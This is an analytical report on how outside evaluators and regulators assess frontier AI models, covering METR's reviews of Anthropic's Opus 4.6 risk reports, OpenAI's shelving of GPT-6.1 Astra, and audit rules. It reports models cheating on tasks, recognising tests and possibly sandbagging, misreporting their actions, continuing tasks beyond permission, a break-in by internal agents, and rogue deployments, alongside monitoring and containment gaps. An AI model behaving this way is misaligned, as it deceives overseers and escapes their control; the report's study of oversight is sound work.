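METR's main objection concerned the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for whether the model had dangerous goals. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and five by its predecessor, though it used different set-ups and detection methods for the two models. The reasoning on three of the eight sabotage routes relied heavily on the alignment assessment, and METR marked it down in all three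 cases.

The second objection was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, though it was very unsure how much that mattered.

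METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

A few weeks of public use can show quite a lot about a model's abilities. Many people were trying to get the most out of Opus 4.6, with all kinds of tools, and no evaluator can match that amount of elicitation. If the model had been able to run a research project on its own, somebody would probably have publicized it. Public use is much weaker evidence about sabotage. A backdoor or poisoned training data is meant to go unnoticed until a later model uses it, so the first weeks would look calm whether or not sabotage had occurred. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying similarly reassured people, but were poor evidence about the particular hazard.

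A lack of reported incidents also depends on how closely someone is looking for them. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If the 10% is a random sample of sessions, a model that misbehaved in ten sessions would have about a 35% chance of not being monitored in any of them. Evidence from public use also arrives only after release, so it cannot help the developer decide whether to release the model.

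METR relied more on later evidence in a companion review. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had also argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if that evidence were all it had. Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had even counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. This wording is much more useful than a plain "we agree" because readers learn from it that the developer's document cannot support the claim by itself, and which outside evidence the claim depends on.

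Some of the reasoning behind these reviews is not public. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report, and several private answers led METR to drop or soften a criticism. In one answer, Anthropic admitted that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

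In an earlier pilot on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions, according to METR (2025). In 2026 METR published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one of the version Anthropic revised in response. The second review drops two significant issues and six minor ones. METR recommends the first review, which better shows how good Anthropic's argument was before anyone outside the company had criticised it.

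### Declining to conclude

According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Apollo Research also tested Opus 4.6 for signs of misalignment but got no meaningful results because the model recognised too often that it was being tested. The critic objects that Anthropic buried this outcome in its system card as a procedural footnote "when it should be a flashing alarm".

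An evaluator is right to report no result from such a test, because a published pass rate would only mislead. An auditor would disclaim an opinion for the same reason, but that disclaimer appears at the top of the auditor's own report and can stop a bank from lending. When an outside evaluator reports no result in a system card, the developer chooses where the statement appears, and it doesn't block anything. A reader who skims the card may well conclude that Apollo found nothing to report.

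The abstract of Anthropic's card lists evaluation awareness among the subjects of the company's own alignment assessment, so Anthropic did not ignore the underlying problem. The critic's complaint is about prominence, and ISA 705 would support that complaint.

Apollo's outcome and METR's "very low" concern the same model, but they are compatible. Apollo was trying to learn from the model's behaviour whether it had bad intentions. METR was judging a longer argument that also relied on the model's limited abilities and Anthropic's safeguards, and it had marked the part about hidden goals "uncertain". Someone who saw only METR's overall conclusion would not guess that Apollo had been unable to reach a conclusion on a central part of the question.

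A developer can also give an evaluator's findings more weight than the evaluator did. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before its release. It had ten business days of access and five tasks for testing the model's abilities. It asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It said that it did not assess the model's alignment, and that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies.

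Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that AI was not producing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. The next sentence reads, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." That can be accurate, because "consistent with" only requires that the findings not contradict the determination, and findings from ten days with five tasks could be consistent with a wide range of speed-ups. A reader who stops at the executive summary will probably think that outsiders confirmed the figure, which METR had expressly not set out to do.

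### What the companies can change

METR discloses the terms on which it publishes, and they vary a good deal.

| Report | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies could redact or anonymise their own information, or leave unannounced, but had no right to approve the report |
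| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off |

In a footnote to the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR explains why it accepted OpenAI's terms. Developers share technical secrets more readily if they can check that none will be published. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that the review would cover confidentiality and not conclusions about risk, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

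The redactions that METR has described look harmless. METR removed some details and exact wording of the assurance checklist from the GPT-5 report, along with longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, according to Sato, who works there. He added that none of this affected the conclusions. In the Opus 4.6 sabotage case, METR saw the full text behind all five of Anthropic's redactions and judged that revealing it would not have told the public much more about the risk. This is a good arrangement because someone who has seen the hidden passages tells the public whether they matter. The exact wording of the checklist is a greater loss, because METR's conclusions depend on the assertions in it, and a careful company lawyer can word an assertion so that it covers much less than it seems to.

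METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) loosened company control the most. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which decided what METR could disclose from it. METR then wrote a public report that no company could veto. It found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but did not have the means to make these highly robust. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

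A company could leave the exercise for any reason before it had approved any of its non-public information for the report, and METR would not announce the departure. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading an unwelcome draft, readers would still have seen a report on four companies. Companies with bad results have the strongest motive to leave, so unannounced departures can make the industry look safer than it is even if every published sentence is correct. Arconic did something similar when it chose which fire test to show the BBA.

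METR also mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, which is a sensible rule as long as it applies to flattering claims too.

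METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Concern for those relationships shaped both the silent exit and its high bar for contesting redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but it calls the exercise a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose. For its reviews of risk reports, it hopes to drop the general veto and let companies check only for sensitive information.

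A commenter on the Frontier Risk Report's Substack summary thought the footnote with these admissions might be the most important part of the document. "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," the commenter wrote. That seems true as long as evaluation is voluntary. A company that dislikes METR's questions can decline to answer and release its model anyway, but without access METR could no longer examine internal agents, unedited reasoning or unreleased models.

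METR has some protection against this pressure. It accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has also evaluated several models, including some from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the companies' involvement, so no developer could review those reports or withdraw from them. But when an evaluator works this way, the developer doesn't answer its checklist, and the evaluator has to wait until the model is public.

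## How do developers decide to release a model on incomplete evidence?

METR can tell the public that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. The developer makes that decision, usually under a framework it wrote itself. These frameworks are easy to apply when a model does badly on tests of a dangerous ability and much harder when it does well.

### The decision rule

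OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes an ability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

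The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Claude Opus 4.6 links capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model reaches one threshold, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

Developers apply such a rule roughly as follows:

1. They name a dangerous ability and set a threshold for it.
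2. They choose tests that any model at the threshold should pass. Anthropic calls these "rule-out" evaluations.
3. If the model fails the tests, they conclude that it is below the threshold and keep the existing safeguards.
4. If the model passes, they can no longer rule the ability out in this way.

Passing does not show that the model has crossed the threshold, because the test covers a skill that is needed to cross it but may not be enough. After step 4, the developer can apply the stronger safeguards anyway, look for other evidence, or hold the model back. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have done all three.

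OpenAI and Anthropic each make the final release decision themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise. At Anthropic, several teams tested Opus 4.6, another internal team criticised their findings, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided. This would be like the maker of the Model H heater writing the criteria, running the laboratory and signing the certificate.

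The choice of thresholds also determines which results can affect a release. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking at any safety level, so no hacking score, however high, could have exceeded one. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and 66% on another, CyberGym. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that its current hacking tests could no longer track progress, and it promised harder tests and more monitoring.

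### Applying safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help to someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology and chemistry, and in February 2026, when it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. By December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*).

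This approach reverses the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive.

| What the tests show | If somebody must prove danger | If the developer must prove its absence |
|---|---|---|
| The model is clearly below the threshold | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |
| The tests cannot settle it | Ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| The model is clearly above the threshold | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

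Putting the burden on the developer makes sense because a model released without necessary safeguards may help somebody make a weapon, which is far worse than blocking a biology student's legitimate question with safeguards that weren't needed.

But with this precaution, the developer needs evidence that the safeguards will stop an attacker, rather than evidence that the model is too weak to help one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of having the dangerous ability. If its safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts, the chance that a given attempt gets dangerous help is 0.3%. If they stop only half, it is 15%. The model is labelled High in both cases. OpenAI addresses this in its 2025 framework by promising Safeguards Reports, which assess how well the protections work, alongside the reports on what a model can do.

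Safeguards against one danger may also do nothing about another. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop an agent from using a password it wasn't authorized to use. Anthropic reserves protection against theft by state-level attackers for ASL-4, so releasing a model under ASL-3 means assuming that no such attacker will steal it and run it without filters.

OpenAI's High level requires safeguards only before deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in an internal test. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said this evidence and the break-in had made its work on safeguards at every stage of training more urgent.

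A developer can only apply stronger safeguards as a precaution if it already has them. Anthropic had ASL-3 protections ready for Opus 4. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was approaching the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4. It was the first Anthropic model to pass the rule-out line on all six short computational biology tasks. In a trial with experts, however, it was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made critical errors that made their protocols unworkable.

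Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below the CBRN-4 threshold. It also admitted that the case for ruling out CBRN-4 was less clear than it would like, and that it had a limited understanding of the likely attackers and the abilities they would need. The decision is defensible because the trial was direct evidence against the danger. Still, Anthropic was less cautious about the remaining doubt than it had been with Opus 4.

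### The Opus 4.6 staff survey

Anthropic had even less test evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. In one, it had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with experimental supporting software but at best 190-fold with the standard software, so the company's usual set-up had understated the model's ability on this task by more than half.

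Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 technical staff that METR later criticised. Respondents judged whether it was more than 50% likely that, within three months, better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five did not at first answer "unlikely", but some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubts that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help, so Anthropic contacted them. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

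| Stage | Unlikely | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | – |
| Anthropic's reported result | 16 | 0 | 0 | – |
| METR's corrected count | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Asking people to explain contradictory answers is reasonable, but Anthropic selected people for follow-up because their answers implied more risk. This made it more likely to find mistakes that overstated risk than mistakes that understated it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called this a minor issue, and METR saw no sign in the summaries it received that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

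METR was more critical of the questions themselves. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 45% chance of replacement would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%. Staff also read in the survey that it was a main input to the safety-level decision, and the questions in the key table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this might encourage cautious staff to understate the model's abilities.

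The sample of 16 was also very small. If it had been random, the first result of five out of 16 would put the share of all technical staff who thought replacement likely or already possible between 11% and 59%, with 95% confidence. Even if the correct count was zero, the share could be as high as 17%. But the sample was not random, because Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users. Heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people without much experience of a model may not know what it can do.

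Even an accurate survey would leave a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the research direction. That would not be full automation, but it could speed up AI development enormously.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic "went forward anyway based on a survey of Anthropic employees". He still agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, and thought that every other developer's system was worse.

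Anthropic acknowledged that this rule-out was "more tenuous than for any previous model", described the result as a "gray zone", and expected that models in the near future could cross the threshold. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case about the risks from misaligned goals. As a precaution, Anthropic prepared that case anyway, as the sabotage report that METR later reviewed.

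The survey therefore probably mattered less to the safeguards than the criticism suggests. It mattered more to the timing, because Anthropic published the sabotage report only after launch. Outsiders would have found any serious error in the argument when people were already using the model.

Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company did not think this posed a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence of coherent, dangerous goals in the model. But it had looked for such goals in the same round of testing, so this reasoning is somewhat circular.

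### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. It had planned to launch the model in October.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes two reasons that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the Wall Street Journal for pulling the model. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users honestly what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

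OpenAI had a much easier decision here than Anthropic had with Opus 4.6, because OpenAI's tests had found bad behaviour, whereas Anthropic had to interpret tests that could no longer rule something out. The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release over a bad result. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that behaved well in every test but might have recognised them all as tests. Redwood Research argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards suggest, partly because models probably recognise tests and might deliberately underperform.

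The comparison with GPT-6 Astra can show that the new model is more deceptive than its predecessor, but if the two are equally deceptive, the new model is acceptable only if GPT-6 Astra was.

Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain told reporters "there's a trade-off" in safety and alignment, and that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Sam Altman described the decision to shelve the model as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

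Further training may fix the behaviour, but repeated attempts make a pass less informative. Suppose a badly behaved version has a 10% chance of passing the tests. If OpenAI trained five such versions and tested each independently, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Readers of the system card would therefore need to know how many versions had failed. The problem would be worse if the training used the same tests, because the model could learn to pass them without becoming more honest.

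### Making the case before training

The day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should set levels of test recognition that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
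- **Containment.** Developers should use versions of the model from the training run to attack the isolated test environment and find gaps in it.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run.

An automatic pause could have stopped the evaluation that OpenAI's on-call staff let continue in June.

OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI now considers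 it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the whole industry show it has sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would compare models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

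Deciding before training would probably be better than deciding at release. By release, a developer has already spent the money on training, and its own staff may have used the model for months. But before training there is no finished model to test, so the safety case would have to combine a forecast of the model's capabilities with evidence about containment and monitoring. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would put different companies' models on a common scale, but it doesn't measure whether a model will exceed its permissions.

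Evidence about containment can be misleading too. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated systems. A successful escape reveals a gap, but if the models fail, OpenAI has to assume that they tried as hard as a future model might.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want common rules. It argued for shared standards by citing the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September. The argument is self-interested, but OpenAI is right that a cautious company can fall behind a less cautious one.

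### Has AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

A release decision can also depend on a claim about the developer itself. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 system card that AI was not producing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. METR was studying the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

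It would be easy to conclude that METR had contradicted the system card, but the two measures differ. METR's figure compares how fast a combined index of benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025, whatever the cause. Anthropic's claim was about the part of the acceleration that AI caused. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. A rough calculation then gives:

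> Increase over the earlier rate = 1.9 − 1 = 0.9
>
> Pace with only AI's contribution = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the earlier rate

That is less than a doubling. Using the ends of METR's interval instead of 1.9 gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, without accounting for the uncertainty in the 80%.

The two estimates also used different models. METR included unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and said this was why its figure was higher than the 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a later Anthropic model. In a newsletter about the study, Mowshowitz notes that the Opus 5.5 card had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Finally, Anthropic's word "sustained" means the doubling has to last, which a rise over a few months may not show.

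The figures don't conflict, but they are close enough to a doubling that the choice of decision rule matters. Under the approach Anthropic took with Opus 4, it would have to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could rule that out, and a range from 1.4 to 2.4 doesn't rule out a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against that policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

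Several other figures for AI's effect on research are much larger, because they measure something else.

| Measure at Anthropic | Estimate | Why it differs from the pace of progress due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's own view of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal polls of individuals |
| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 rate | Coding is only part of research |
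| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Includes other causes |

METR had good reason to treat the staff polls as very weak evidence, as it did. In a survey it published in May (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. The code figure also provides some evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that it implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

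Anthropic's benchmark index also has weaknesses. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it gives more weight to coding and multi-step computer tasks than the public index it is based on. METR warned that tasks whose answers are easy to check may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

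Readers can check little of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had also refused a few requests for data. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and that its team disagreed on some points.

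McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a serious argument, but readers need to know what drives the speed-up to compare the study with the system card. If AI's share were 100% instead of 80%, AI alone would account for almost a doubling.

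### Do evaluation reports explain why their results imply safety?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers publish test results and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how the results support the conclusion.

His examples came from three companies. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it still believed the model lacked dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores to human performance. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the thresholds of concern for biological weapons but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant.

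He also suspected that the companies' tests failed to bring out everything their models could do. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but had scored 0.51 when METR did, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind's score on a similar test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

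Stein-Perlman wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and he thought this "should be easy". Developers say it is harder than it looks. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic argued that parts of its thresholds involve fundamental uncertainty and that evaluations may have to rely more on expert judgement. This is a fair reason not to promise an exact pass mark for every test, but experts can still write down their reasons and describe a result that would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

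That card answers much of the criticism. Anthropic identified the survey as its main evidence, stated which tests no longer counted, and translated several test scores into hours of expert work. It used the highest score any version of the model reached during training, and ran its AI research tests 30 times each, which partly answers the complaint about weak testing. METR could criticise the survey in such detail because Anthropic had published the original figures of 11, 3 and 2 and privately shared the questions.

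Developers' explanations for releasing models have improved more than their evidence. In 2025 Stein-Perlman could not tell why Anthropic thought Sonnet 4 was safe. In 2026 METR could follow Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, but found it inadequate. The improvement is uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a study of chemical and biological test results, found that developers still disclosed little in some areas, and it asked for more transparency there. Anthropic also did not set a pass mark for its staff survey beforehand. It wrote only that it would "broadly expect" a model at the threshold to receive many affirmative answers, so it is unclear whether the original five out of 16 were already too many.

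## What must an AI audit or certificate say about its limits?

Anthropic chose to publish the survey figures that METR later criticised, and OpenAI chose what to tell METR about its models. Legislators, companies and standards bodies have begun to replace some of these choices with rules. Most of the rules specify who needs an outside assessment and how often, but few require the assessor to state what the tests left out, what the conclusion assumes, or what would make it out of date.

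### Illinois and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

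Much of the Act concerns a framework for catastrophic risks, which the company writes, publishes and carries out. The framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A company could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework. Anthropic's policy for Opus 4.6 set no formal threshold for hacking, so a compliance auditor might not have objected to the model's near-perfect score on Cybench.

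MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the bill became law, adds that auditors must look for "material gaps". An auditor could object to a missing threshold if the phrase includes gaps in the framework itself, but not if it means only gaps in compliance.

A compliance audit can still find problems that a model tester would miss. For example, an auditor could ask whether on-call staff followed the company's rules when a monitor raised an alarm, which would have been a useful question at OpenAI in June 2026.

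By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If the final Act uses the same definition, the company need not publish a report for a model kept for internal research, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The company's framework must still deal with internal use.

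California legislators have considered two bills on AI assessors. AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have made a certificate's scope much more important, since a certificate based only on tests for biological risks should not protect a developer after a cyberattack.

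### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from security threats. The Article does not require an outsider to do any of the testing.

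CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the Act. According to the summary of the relevant appendices in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. The developer may go without them if the model is comparably safe to one that has already been shown to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

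The first exception avoids unnecessary work when a company releases a smaller version of an old model. But it also lets the developer rely on a judgement that the two models are similar. Such judgements can be wrong, as when GS Yuasa's industrial battery cells seemed similar to the ones on the 787.

The Code's rules on access are unusually specific. Their examples of adequate access include the model's written reasoning, its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text), and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with this access could check much more than one who can only type questions and read the answers.

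The Code also comes closer than the other rules to setting a validity period. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must justify accepting the model's risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public may see only a summary.

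The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers models, not the products (AI systems) built on them. Developers are supposed to consider the software their model may be integrated into, but a company that builds a medical chatbot on somebody else's model cannot treat the developer's report as an assessment of the chatbot.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

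In clauses quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside assessor, and a committee of independent board members. The outside assessor examines whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

The company decides what its filter is intended to do, so a filter designed to block only the most obvious questions about pathogens could operate exactly as intended. The Model H heater's electrical cutout would also operate as intended even if the caravan filled with carbon monoxide.

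The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor and states that models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it does not establish a common auditor or specify a test method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The four clauses set no minimum access for the assessor and no expiry date for findings. The assessor's reports go to the board committee, and the clauses do not mention publishing them, yet the signatories expect the arrangement to give the public confidence.

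### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Companies can already buy certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies and procedures a company uses to govern its use or development of AI. A certifier checks, for example, whether the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and follows up on problems. The company defines the boundaries of the management system, so a certificate may cover only one product line or subsidiary. These certificates normally last three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

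As with ISO 9001, the certificate does not cover the product, so the developer could replace its model the day after the audit and keep it. This doesn't matter if the buyer wants to know whether a supplier has somebody in charge of AI risk, but it does if a salesperson uses the certificate to answer a question about whether the chatbot leaks personal data.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is closer to a product certificate. It includes quarterly technical tests of the agent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer the certificate together with a SOC 2 examination of the provider's controls.

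The combination covers more than either part alone. But the tests cover only a particular agent, which its maker may have built on another company's model. They do not show how that model behaves with different software, or whether the model's developer can contain it during training. If a buyer later gives the agent access to the payroll system, the agent is also no longer running under the conditions in which it was tested.

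Quarterly testing narrows the gap between the tested version and the current one without closing it. Suppose a company tests its agent and then changes it every two weeks:

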